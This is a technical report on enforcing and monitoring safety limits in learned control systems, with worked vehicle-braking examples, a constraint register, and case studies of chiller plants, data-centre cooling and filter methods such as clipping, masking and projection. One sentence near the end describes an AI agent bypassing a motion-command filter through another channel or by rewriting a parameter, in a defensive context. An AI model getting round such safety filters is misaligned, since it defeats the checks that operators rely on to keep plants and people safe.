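# Enforced and monitored safety constraints in learned control systems

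## What a learned controller is and what it means to guarantee a constraint

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by repeatedly measuring it, computing a command and sending that command. A thermostat does this for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. Traditionally, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands, often starting from a model of the physics. In a learned controller, an algorithm derives the rule from data by adjusting the parameters of a function, usually a neural network, until its commands do the job well. It does this either by trial and error or by imitating an expert. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists applications including drones, driving, power electronics, process control and the tapering of medication.

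Most of these systems must stay within limits. For example, a robot arm must not strike the person beside it, and the voltage on a power line must stay within its allowed range. A designer can make some limits hold by construction, but can only monitor others and have an alarm or a fallback ready. Distinguishing the two cases requires some notation and a precise definition of a guarantee.

### The feedback loop

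Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a vehicle, a robot or the chillers that cool an office block. The state, x, is the set of quantities that describe the plant at a given moment, such as position, speed or temperature. The command, u, is what the controller sends at one step; in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the usual word is "action". The policy, π, is the trained function that turns measurements into commands. At step k the policy computes u(k) = π(x(k)), and the plant moves to its next state:

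x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

The function f describes the plant's dynamics, or how the plant responds. The term w is the disturbance, which is anything that acts on the plant but that the controller didn't choose, such as a gust of wind or an unexpected slope. The policy then reads the new state and the loop starts again.

Real policies usually receive sensor readings rather than the state x itself. These readings are noisy and may omit part of the state (a single camera image does not show speed). Much of the theory sets this difficulty aside. For instance, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) assumes direct but noisy access to the state and does not address how to estimate it.

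A limit takes the form g(x, u) ≤ 0, where g is positive when the plant or the command exceeds the limit. For a speed limit of 25 m/s, g is the speed minus 25. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the designer may know f and g only in part, or not at all, and must then estimate what is unknown from data.

### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The state is the distance to the wall, d, and the speed, v. The command u is the amount of braking. Over a time step of length Δt, the speed drops by uΔt and the distance shrinks by vΔt − ½uΔt². Two limits apply: the policy must not command more than 5 m/s² of braking (u − 5 ≤ 0), and the vehicle must not pass through the wall (−d ≤ 0).

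The braking limit applies to a number the controller outputs, so a line of code can compare that number with 5 before sending it, and this check requires no knowledge of the vehicle. The wall limit applies to where the vehicle will be later, which the controller influences only through f, so nobody can tell from u alone whether d will stay positive. Brunke and colleagues also distinguish input constraints, such as actuator limits, from state constraints, such as the lane a self-driving car must keep to. They observe that in practice input constraints are typically strict, while state constraints may be looser. This is probably in large part because a designer must know how the system behaves to enforce a state constraint.

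How much room does the vehicle need? The brakes have to absorb all of its kinetic energy, so ½mv² = mbd, where m is the mass and b the braking deceleration. The mass cancels, which leaves

d = v²/(2b)

*Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) derives the same formula with tyre friction times gravity in place of b. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops in four seconds, over a distance of 400/10 = 40 m.

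Now suppose that the vehicle is 30 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s, and the policy has not braked. Both limits hold, since the command is zero, well under 5, and there are 30 m of clear road ahead. But a collision is already unavoidable, because full braking over those 30 m only reduces v² from 400 to 100, and the vehicle hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. A check on d ≥ 0 would detect no violation during those two seconds.

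Roboticists call this situation an inevitable collision state. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that for a braking point mass the region of such states grows with the square of the speed, although the obstacle stays the same size. In the running example, a vehicle at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop and one at 40 m/s needs 160 m.

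Meeting a limit now is therefore weaker than being safe. A state is safe if some sequence of commands keeps every limit satisfied from that moment on. For the vehicle the test is d ≥ v²/(2b), and the states that pass it form an invariant set, which the plant never leaves if given the right commands. Few plants have such a simple formula. LaValle imagines a small aircraft that flies into a cave of branching corridors. It has not hit anything yet, but it may have no way out. If so, every earlier state from which it could not avoid entering the cave was also unsafe. Schoellig and colleagues note that the standard method for computing the largest safe set works on a grid over the states, and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

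### What a guarantee rests on

"If the vehicle always keeps d ≥ v²/(2b), it never hits the wall." This is true only if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² immediately, the measured distance and speed are correct, the wall stays where it is, and the vehicle starts with enough room.

The timing of checks also matters. *CIPS* (2026), a paper on how long a system can safely go between checks, notes that runtime safety methods typically assume instantaneous or fixed-rate monitoring. If checks run every tenth of a second, a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 2 m between them. A check that looks only at the current state passes the vehicle at 41 m from the wall. By the next check it is 39 m away, and even with full braking it hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

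Every guarantee has this conditional form: if the assumptions hold, the limit holds. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state it formally. They separate an abstract guarantee, which someone has proved about a model and the data that went into it, from an operational guarantee, which is a fact about the real system in its real surroundings. The assumptions join the two:

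(the property holds for the model) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the property holds for the real system)

When an assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the machine. An accident may or may not follow. One such assumption is that the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as the data used to calibrate its monitor. Once that stops being true, the monitor's stated confidence level is no longer justified.

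Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they gave to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare, even in papers that used them. Many of the safety guarantees held only from a declared set of starting states, just as the vehicle's guarantee holds only from 40 m or more. The survey left out papers without a clear guarantee, so it probably represents the more careful part of the field. A reviewer who reads "guaranteed safe" should expect some of the conditions to be unstated.

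The guaranteed property can also be weakened. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the common practice of proving "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count a violation against the system if another party made it inevitable. A car proven safe in this sense may still be in a crash.

### Three levels of assurance

Researchers sort constraints by how firmly they hold, and Brunke and colleagues give the usual three levels. A hard constraint requires g ≤ 0 at every step, so the vehicle does not hit the wall on any run that the assumptions cover.

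A probabilistic constraint requires g ≤ 0 with probability at least p. The formula in Brunke and colleagues applies to each step separately, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. The per-step version can be much weaker. If p = 0.999 per step and violations at different steps were independent, the chance of a 1,000-step run without violations would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Violations are rarely independent, and if they cluster in a few bad runs, the chance is much higher. In the worst case, every run could contain exactly one violation and the per-step constraint would still hold.

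Soft constraints only encourage the plant to stay within the limit. One method relaxes the limit to g ≤ ε and adds to the objective a penalty that grows with ε. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, where any local optimum is also global, a large enough penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be met. Relaxing the limit also helps when the hard constraint cannot be met. At 30 m from the wall, an optimiser with a hard constraint has no solution to return, while one with a suitable penalty still returns full braking.

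The other common soft form, used often in reinforcement learning, bounds the expected total of violations over a run. Because this bounds only the average, a single run can far exceed the limit. For example, a limit of one violating step per run allows 99 runs with no violations and one with 100 violating steps.

The right level depends on the damage a violation would cause and on what the designer knows about the plant. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a loss of aircraft attitude, and notes that they require an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It finds soft constraints adequate for exploration in simulation, for preferences, and for small overshoots from which the plant can recover. Krasowski and colleagues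 add that probabilistic methods suit plants whose errors and disturbances cannot be given fixed bounds. They say that hard guarantees need a conformant model, which is one whose predicted set of outcomes contains everything the real plant can do.

### Enforced, monitored and trained-in constraints

Three terms describe what, if anything, acts on the plant when the policy is about to break a limit, which the level of assurance does not specify.

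An *enforced constraint* is a limit that the method cannot violate as long as its stated assumptions hold. In the example, a safety filter (a component between policy and plant that changes unsafe commands) could predict the vehicle's position after the next command and apply full braking if the remaining distance would be too short.

A *monitored constraint* is a limit that the system measures or predicts during operation, with a threshold that triggers a response. The vehicle might call a remote operator when its distance crosses a threshold. Whether it then stops in time depends on the operator.

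A *trained-in constraint* is a limit that the policy has learned to stay within during training but that nothing enforces at run time. For example, the designer penalises collisions in the simulator, but after training the network's output goes to the brakes unchecked. Papers on "constrained" reinforcement learning often provide this kind of constraint, though their titles do not make that obvious.

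Computer scientists who check software as it runs made a similar distinction earlier. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes runtime verification as passive: the monitor receives events and flags violations. Runtime enforcement anticipates incorrect behaviour and counters it before it happens. Runtime adaptation falls between the two, since it may let a violation occur and then limits the damage. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) keeps the same distinction for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. In this report's terms, verification and adaptation both yield monitored constraints.

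A monitor and its response together enforce a limit if the threshold lies early enough, the response is automatic, and someone has shown that the response works from every state in which it can trigger. Without that proof, the same hardware only monitors the limit. The three terms also do not match the three levels one to one, since a filter that relies on a probabilistic model enforces its limit only with some probability.

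### Why learning sharpens the question

The designer of a classical controller usually starts from a model, and Brunke and colleagues say this approach provides guarantees for known operating conditions. A trained network has no such derivation. Schoellig and colleagues' comparison of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic". Krasowski and colleagues point out that even a correctly specified reward leaves the policy without a guarantee, partly because such policies struggle in states unlike those seen in training. A network that has only braked from 20 m/s, for example, has had no practice with the 62.5 m that 25 m/s requires. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) names compounding errors as a further cause of trouble, since one poor command can take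 the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next command is likely to be worse. The experiments in *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) show the effect in robots that learned from demonstrations. Faced with clutter, new distracting objects and outside pushes, the unprotected policies frequently drifted out of the safe set, but the same policies stayed inside it when a recovery controller could step in. Safe behaviour may also transfer less well than skill. For *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fly a simulated quadcopter by copying either a teacher that took account of risk or one that ignored it. The networks copied both teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but on new destinations they were considerably worse at copying the safe one. The paper also proves, for a simple class of linear systems,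 that the best safe controller can change more abruptly from task to task than the best unsafe one, which would make it harder to learn from examples.

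## Listing the constraints and deciding which are enforced

A trained network brings no guarantee of its own, so the designer has to establish, limit by limit, what else keeps the plant within bounds. A constraint register is a table for doing this. Each row holds one limit, with its number, its unit and the quantity it applies to, followed by the answers to four questions:

1. Does anything check the limit before the command reaches the plant?
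2. Can the check always return an admissible command?
3. Does it rely on a prediction, and from which model?
4. What happens if the check fails or is late?

### From the answers to a class

A limit is at best trained-in if nothing acts on it at run time, and monitored if it only triggers a response. To count as enforced, it must meet four conditions. A check must sit between the policy and the plant, and that check must always have an admissible command to send. Any prediction the check uses must have a known error bound, and the plant must stay within the limit even if the check fails.

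The vehicle's braking limit is easy to enforce. One line of code caps the commanded braking at 5 m/s², which requires no model and always leaves a command to send. The wall limit is harder to enforce because the filter has to predict the stopping distance, which depends on the assumed braking of 5 m/s². The filter can return an admissible command only while the vehicle still has room to stop. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, for example, no command is admissible. The row for the wall limit therefore has to list the states from which the filter works.

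Enforcing the wall limit also depends on timing. Suppose the filter runs every tenth of a second and finds the vehicle 42 m from the wall, still moving at 20 m/s. It can wait one more cycle, because the next check will order full braking at 40 m. If the computer stalls for half a second instead, braking starts at 32 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 9 m/s (the square root of 400 − 2·5·32). Now suppose the brakes engage automatically whenever no fresh command arrives within a tenth of a second. The vehicle then starts braking at 40 m and just stops in time. Both designs use the same filter and model, but only the second enforces the wall limit during a stall.

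Official advice on industrial plants gives this default similar weight. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner bodies, advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to keep a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation. It also warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of such plants, and that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. "The operator will intervene" is therefore a weak entry in the last column unless someone has measured how long the operator takes to intervene.

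A limit that depends on a prediction should count as enforced only if someone has bounded the prediction's error and written the bound in the limit's row of the register. Otherwise, a designer could call almost any limit enforced by assuming that the model is correct. "The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² on dry asphalt" is acceptable because a track test could refute it. A limit that relies on a neural network's forecast without an error bound is monitored, even if a filter uses that forecast to reject commands in advance.

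Some limits on commands depend on the current state. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a control problem for chemical plants in which the command must lie in a set that can change with the state, and the state must stay within its own limits with at least a stated probability. Checking the command requires a sensor reading but no forecast, so the limit on it can still be enforced, assuming, among other things, that the sensor is accurate.

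### A chiller plant with 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail to fill in most of a register. A team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, ran live tests of a learned controller at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test took three months, one of them in the summer and autumn of 2021. The controller ran the plant that chills the water used to cool the buildings' air. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including each chiller's water temperature, the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. It used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the rule-based program it replaced, called the sequence of operations.

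The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on future sensor readings. The command limits always had to hold. For example, each chiller's temperature setting had to lie between 40 and 52 °F, and the controller could discard any candidate outside that range before sending it. A typical limit on readings would be that a certain temperature sensor must not exceed 45 °F during the coming minutes. Future readings depend on the weather, the heat the building gives off and the lasting effects of commands, so the controller needed a model to predict them.

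Even writing the list was difficult. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to spell out every limit in advance. The team revised the list with Trane during the project. Some command limits conflicted, so no command could satisfy them all. The first draft of a register is likely to contain similar mistakes.

The algorithm treats the two kinds of limit in turn. It first generates candidate commands on a grid that is denser near the previous command, and it drops any partial candidate that already breaks a command limit. Without the limits, even a coarse grid would hold about 10 million candidates; with them, about 100,000 remain. Ten neural networks then score each candidate. Every network takes 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings, and predicts the energy use along with the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained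 readings will reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, the controller keeps a candidate only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is a margin factor, which the team set to 1. With a limit of 45 °F, a candidate with a mean of 44.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 comes to 44.7 and stays in. If the networks disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 0.9, the sum would be 45.2 and the controller would discard it.

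The controller normally sends the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement. In 5% of steps it explores instead, choosing at random with a preference for candidates that look promising but uncertain. If no candidates remain, the sequence of operations takes over.

The controller checks both kinds of limit before it sends a command, but the register separates them because the check on readings depends on a prediction. The margin σ measures how far the ten networks disagree, and they can all be wrong in the same direction. In an early version of the model, for example, the commands it was supposed to evaluate had little effect on its predictions. The margin also covers only 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues found it "impossible to guarantee" a hard constraint on future readings, and very hard to choose penalty values for a soft one. They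 therefore designed the controller to respect these limits if its prediction model was correct, and adjusted it by hand where necessary. Small violations were acceptable at these sites. By the rule above, the 24 limits on readings are monitored.

One decision can need two rows. A chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once in two hours, which a program can enforce using a record of past switching. But before turning a chiller off, the controller also has to know whether the remaining ones can cool the building for the next two hours, which is much further ahead than the networks predict. The team used engineering knowledge and historical data to write rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the networks. These rules may well be more reliable than extending the networks' forecasts to two hours, but they still predict the cooling load rather than enforce a limit on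 it.

The building management system added its own checks and could modify a command before passing it to the equipment. The 59 limits hold for the learned controller's recommendations, but they hold for the commands the equipment receives only if any later changes also respect them. The register should therefore record which component handles the command last. Handing control back to the fallback, the sequence of operations, does not automatically keep every limit on the list either. When the team compared the two controllers, it found several cases in which the sequence of operations had taken actions that the learned controller's constraints ruled out, and it relaxed those constraints.

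The remaining safeguards at the two sites responded to events. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's commands. If the controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command, the system disabled it automatically. Either the team or Trane could also disable it by hand. The software filled short gaps in the sensor readings with earlier measurements, so the filter could sometimes be working from old data, which also belongs in the last column.

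### Google's data centres in 2018

The algorithm came from an earlier system. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's software went from recommending cooling settings, which operators then applied, to applying them directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible commands. The article lists eight safety mechanisms, which serve quite different purposes.

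Two-layer verification comes closest to enforcement. The cloud software checked each command against a list of constraints from the operators, and the local control system then checked it against its own. This enforces limits on the command itself, and the local check still works if the cloud software has a fault. For limits on temperature, the cloud software relied on a neural network's prediction, so checking the command alone a second time adds little. Google also restricted the optimiser to a narrower operating range, which is easy to enforce, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

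The software also removed low-confidence actions. This makes the predictions that other limits depend on more trustworthy, but it does not correspond to any limit on the plant, so it belongs in the prediction column of those limits' rows. There, a reviewer can ask how often confident predictions turned out wrong.

A constraint that relies on continuous monitoring and automatic failover is a monitored constraint. Gamble and Gao write that the system moved to a neutral state if the AI violated a safety constraint, so it responded only after a violation. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the AI's. Both protect the plant only once a person notices the problem and acts.

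The other mechanisms concern what happens after a failure. On-site rules served as the fallback controller, and a smooth transfer to them prevented sudden changes. Constant communication between the cloud and the site mattered because a command computed in the cloud can arrive late or not at all.

### Controllers reported since 2025

The same questions apply to newer systems, and the answers vary more than the systems' safety descriptions suggest. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) covers two controllers that chose thermostat settings in occupied housing. A fixed layer blocked any setting below 17 °C, whichever controller was running. The layer enforces this limit because it can always send 17 °C instead, without needing a forecast. The air temperature is a separate limit, which the thermostat monitors by measuring it and calling for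 heat. If the furnace fails on a cold night, the setting stays at 17 °C while the rooms cool, so the paper's conclusion that the layer ensured the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures, whatever the policy did, does not follow.

In the chiller plant, too, the water temperature could differ from the setting. At one point a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so a setting of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F by the main sensor. The controller learned to use a setting of 47 °F. If the chiller's sensor had read 2 °F lower than the main sensor instead, a setting of 45 °F would have produced water at 47 °F and broken a 45 °F limit on the supply temperature.

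Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. It set the fan speeds and valve openings of the cooling units, and the main safety limit was 25 °C in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air. Training applied this limit through a penalty in the reward. In operation, the policy's smoothed outputs went directly to the cooling units, and the paper describes no component that checked them against 25 °C or took control away when an aisle grew too warm. The limit is trained-in because no mechanism would have stopped a bad command. Zhan and colleagues observed no violation in more than 2,000 hours, which is evidence of how the policy behaved in those rooms but does not change the limit's class.

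Smoothing should be listed separately under delay. Each command was the average of the policy's current output and its previous four, at five-minute intervals. If the policy's output jumped from 40% to 100% fan speed, the first command would be 52%, and the command would reach 100% only after 20 minutes. Averaging keeps every command between 0 and 100%, so the range limit still holds, but it slows the response to a sudden rise in temperature.

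Process plants have begun to use learned controllers too. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced in October that several reinforcement learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them and then connected them to the production control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would apply. Those functions have the advantage of not depending on what the agents learned, but they may either enforce a limit or only monitor it. A function that caps a valve command enforces a limit on the command, whereas one that shuts a unit down at a measured pressure only monitors the pressure, unless someone has shown that the shutdown always comes early enough. The announcement doesn't list individual limits, so a reviewer would need the plant's own list to fill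 in the rows.

### Training and deployment

Whether a limit is enforced or monitored can differ between training and deployment, so the register needs a column for each. Bloor and colleagues make a similar distinction, reserving the term "safe reinforcement learning" for methods that keep the system safe during learning. The difference matters most when a policy learns on the real plant, because a policy that learns a limit from penalties has to break the limit, or at least come close, before it can learn anything from them.

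In a simulator this does no harm, and the training column for the agents at Fadhili could note this. Zhan and colleagues instead avoided the problem by training on 15 to 20 months of logs from the rooms' conventional controllers, so training involved no trial commands on the servers.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and trained their controller on the live plant. The controller explored at 5% of steps, or about 14 times in a full day of control. It chose exploratory commands only from candidates that had already passed both filters, so the command limits held as firmly during learning as at other times. The limits on readings were less secure because their filter was a learned model. The team retrained it every day, so evidence about one day's filter did not automatically apply to the next day's.

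*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a newer controller that also learns daily, deployed on the chilled-water valves of building cooling equipment. It learns on the device without a simulator and combines a nightly learner with a "structural safety envelope". A fixed envelope can stay the same while the policy changes overnight, whereas someone has to test a trained-in limit again after each update. The housing controller's two safeguards show this difference. It began by imitating the historical controller, which kept its first live commands reasonable, but that protection could fade as the policy moved away from its starting point. The 17 °C floor on the setting did not depend on what the policy learned.

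Tests before deployment fit in neither column, because they supply evidence and do not act on the plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes two safeguards for data centres: replacing an unsafe command with the nearest admissible one, and evaluating candidate policies in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the facility. Only the replacement checks each command before it reaches the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, outlines a longer path from simulation through tests with real hardware to a "shadow mode", in which the policy receives live data but the system only logs its commands. Shadow mode directly shows whether the policy would break a command limit, but it provides much less evidence about temperatures, because the plant never receives the logged commands and so never responds to them.

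### A filled register

The register below lists six limits from these examples. We assume that the vehicle's policy learned in a simulator and that the vehicle brakes automatically at 5 m/s² if no command arrives within a tenth of a second. The 45 °F limit represents the chiller plant's 24 limits on readings.

| Limit | Checked before the plant? | Always an admissible command? | Prediction | If the check fails or is late | During training | In deployment |
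|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: braking at most 5 m/s² | Yes | Yes, 5 m/s² | None | Brakes apply at 5 m/s² | Simulated only | Enforced |
| Vehicle: no contact with the wall | Yes | Only with room to stop, plus one cycle of travel | Stopping distance, assuming at least 5 m/s² | Brakes apply after 0.1 s | Simulated only | Enforced from those states |
| Chiller plant: temperature setting of 40 to 52 °F | Yes | No, other limits may conflict | None | Rule-based program takes over | Enforced on the policy's commands | Enforced on the policy's commands |
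| Chiller plant: supply water at most 45 °F | Yes, by forecast | No | Ten networks, 15 minutes ahead, no error bound | Rule-based program takes over if no command remains or a violation is too large | Monitored | Monitored |
| Data centre: cold aisle at most 25 °C | No | No check | None at run time | No automatic response described | Learned from logs, no live trials | Trained-in |
| House: air at least 17 °C | No, only the thermostat setting | No check on air temperature | None | Thermostat calls for heat, if the heating works | Monitored | Monitored |

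## Enforcing limits on commands

Limits on commands, such as the vehicle's braking limit, are the easiest to enforce because checking them doesn't require a model of the plant. Let U(x) be the set of admissible commands in state x. A check between the policy and the plant only has to ensure that the command lies in U(x), however badly the policy behaves. For this to work, U(x) must contain at least one command, and nothing may change the command after the check.

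### Clipping, rate limits and bounded outputs

The simplest method is clipping, which moves a number outside the range from l to h to the nearer end:

u′ = min(max(u, l), h)

If the vehicle's policy outputs a braking command of 7 m/s² and the limit is 5 m/s², clipping reduces the command to 5 m/s². A rate limit uses the same clipping formula, with the lower bound l set to the previous command minus the largest permitted change, and the upper bound h set to the previous command plus that change.

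Rate limits can affect other limits. Suppose braking may increase by at most 1 m/s² every tenth of a second, for the passengers' comfort. From 20 m/s, the vehicle then brakes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s² before it reaches 5, and it needs about 44 m to stop instead of 40. A designer who adds this rate limit also has to make braking start about 4 m earlier.

A bounded output layer builds the range into the network. The last layer computes a number z, and the controller sends

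u = l + (h − l)(1 + tanh z)/2

Since tanh z always lies between −1 and 1, u cannot leave the range. For the brakes, z = 0 gives 2.5 m/s² and z = 2 gives 4.9 m/s². Near the ends of the range, u barely changes with z, which can slow learning there.

Neither method handles invalid output. If a numerical fault makes the network return "not a number", the test "if u > 5, send 5" evaluates to false and the invalid value goes through. *PaCo-VLA* (2026), a design for robot arms that work in contact with objects, therefore first checks that each proposed command is finite and recent. If a command fails either check, the controller softens the arm, increases its damping, and pauses the task.

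### Masking, replacement and projection

Some limits apply to several commands jointly, so clipping each command separately is not enough to enforce them. Let φ(x, u) be 1 if command u is admissible in state x and 0 otherwise.

Masking lets the policy choose only among admissible commands. For a policy that assigns a probability to each of a finite list of commands, the masked policy is

π′(u | x) = φ(x, u) π(u | x) / Σ φ(x, v) π(v | x)

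where the sum runs over all commands v. Suppose the vehicle's policy gives braking levels of 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 m/s² probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Masking removes 7.5 and divides the other probabilities by 0.9, giving 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The chiller controller's search, which drops inadmissible candidates before scoring them, works on the same principle.

Masking is harder with continuous commands. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole command range onto the admissible range, and their version requires both to be boxes with the same centre. Rescaling 0 to 10 onto 2.5 to 7.5 turns a request for 10 into 7.5, but it also turns 7 into 6, although 7 was admissible. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one network to generate admissible commands and a second to choose among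 them. This handles irregular sets, but the first network can make mistakes, and the paper explicitly does not aim to guarantee that the constraints are satisfied, so such a limit is trained-in unless a further check is added.

Replacement sends the policy's command if it is admissible and a substitute ψ(x) if it is not:

u′ = u if φ(x, u) = 1, otherwise ψ(x)

The substitute can be a fixed fail-safe command, such as full braking, or a random admissible one. A related method, resampling, draws new commands from the policy until one passes. It needs a cap on attempts and a substitute for when they run out, or the command may arrive late.

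Projection sends the admissible command nearest to the one requested:

u′ = the v in U(x) that minimises ‖v − u‖²

Suppose the vehicle can steer as well as brake, and the designer limits the total commanded acceleration to 5 m/s². If u₁ is the braking acceleration and u₂ the sideways acceleration, the limit is u₁² + u₂² ≤ 25, a disc of radius 5. The policy outputs (6, 4.5), which has length √(36 + 20.25) = 7.5. Clipping each number to 5 gives (5, 4.5), which has length 6.7 and still exceeds the limit. The nearest point of the disc lies on the line from (6, 4.5) to the centre, so projection multiplies both numbers by 5/7.5 and gives the command (4, 3).

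This command is admissible, but it brakes at only 4 m/s², so the vehicle takes 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A replacement rule that sends (5, 0), full braking and no steering, stops it in 40 m. Projection returns the admissible command closest to the policy's original command, which isn't necessarily the safest one.

### Conflicts, order and what happens after the check

Suppose a second limit requires the vehicle to brake at 4.5 m/s² or more near the wall. Projecting (6, 4.5) onto the disc gives (4, 3), and raising the braking to 4.5 then gives (4.5, 3), which has length 5.4 and breaks the first limit. If the braking limit is applied first, the request already meets it, but the projection then reduces the braking to 4 m/s² and breaks it. Both orders fail even though some commands, such as (4.5, 2), satisfy both limits. Projecting onto both limits at once gives a valid command, with 4.5 m/s²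 of braking and about 2.179 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Rounding 2.179 up to 2.18 would put the command just outside the disc.

The order of operations can matter for a single number too. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) describes a "safety contract" for learned robot policies that consists of bounds for each joint and a speed limit. The software clips the command to the bounds, limits the speed and then clips again, because limiting the speed can push the command back outside the bounds. For a single joint, this happens only when the two limits conflict. Suppose a joint must not exceed 90° and may move 2° per step, but someone has pushed it to 95°. The speed limit allows 93° to 97°, so no command satisfies both limits. The final clip sets the command to 90°, which breaks the speed limit. Without that clip, the command would be 93°, which is outside the bounds. The order of operations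 determines which limit is broken, so the designer should choose it deliberately and record the choice in the register.

In the chiller project, the conflict became apparent when some control cycles produced no command. Luo and colleagues traced this to certain combinations of limits, some of which used values that a facility manager had picked. A conflict can therefore appear when somebody changes a setting, long after the software has passed its tests. If all the limits are linear, the software can run a standard calculation called a linear program whenever a setting changes, to check whether any command satisfies them all.

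Commands can change after they pass a correct check. The building management system at the chiller sites could modify them, and even processing that looks harmless can produce a command that breaks a limit. For example, a pump might have to avoid speeds between 40% and 50% because it vibrates there. A policy that alternates between 38% and 52% satisfies this limit, but if a later component averages consecutive commands, the pump runs at 45%. The last check should therefore come after the last component that can change the command.

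An agent could also bypass a filter that only limits direct motion commands, by using another command channel or rewriting a parameter. *ROSClaw* (2026), a framework that lets AI agents operate robots, therefore applies speed bounds to direct motion commands and blocks every interface that is not on an approved list. A separate emergency stop works independently of the agent.

### An early comparison of the three methods

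Several years ago, Krasowski and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare replacement, projection and masking. They used small problems, training policies to balance an inverted pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane under bounded disturbances. They tested five learning algorithms, counting the discrete and continuous versions of one algorithm separately, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. Training took 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All three methods used a plant model to decide which commands were safe and worked with the same set of safe states, so the experiment tested how each method changes a command.

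The unprotected policies still violated the limits after training had converged, while the protected ones never did. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe commands with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened considerably less than projection. The pendulum task was too easy to show much difference between the methods. With discrete PPO, nearly every variant averaged a reward between −0.07 and −0.15, where zero is perfect. The exception was projection with the policy trained as if it had chosen the corrected commands itself. That variant averaged −0.52, and its filter changed 28% of the commands.

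On the quadrotor, both replacement and projection gave the best results when a penalty was subtracted from the reward each time the filter intervened. The penalty also reduced the number of interventions. Krasowski and colleagues also found projection awkward in practice because small numerical errors left the optimiser without a solution, so they had to reuse an earlier result or switch to a fail-safe controller. Projected commands also lie on the edge of the safe set, which often left fewer safe commands for the next step.

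They recommended projection only if a suitable optimisation problem was already available. That is reasonable advice for a first design, but two stabilisation tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking. A random safe command may do little harm to a quadrotor that only has to hover, but it could ruin a delicate assembly task.

### Projection in the policy or in the environment

During training, a designer can treat projection as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives only the policy's original command and the outcome. Alternatively, the projection can be the policy's last layer, so that the algorithm adjusts the network using gradients computed through it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Both apply the same projection before commands reach the plant, so they enforce the limits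 equally well, but they affect learning differently.

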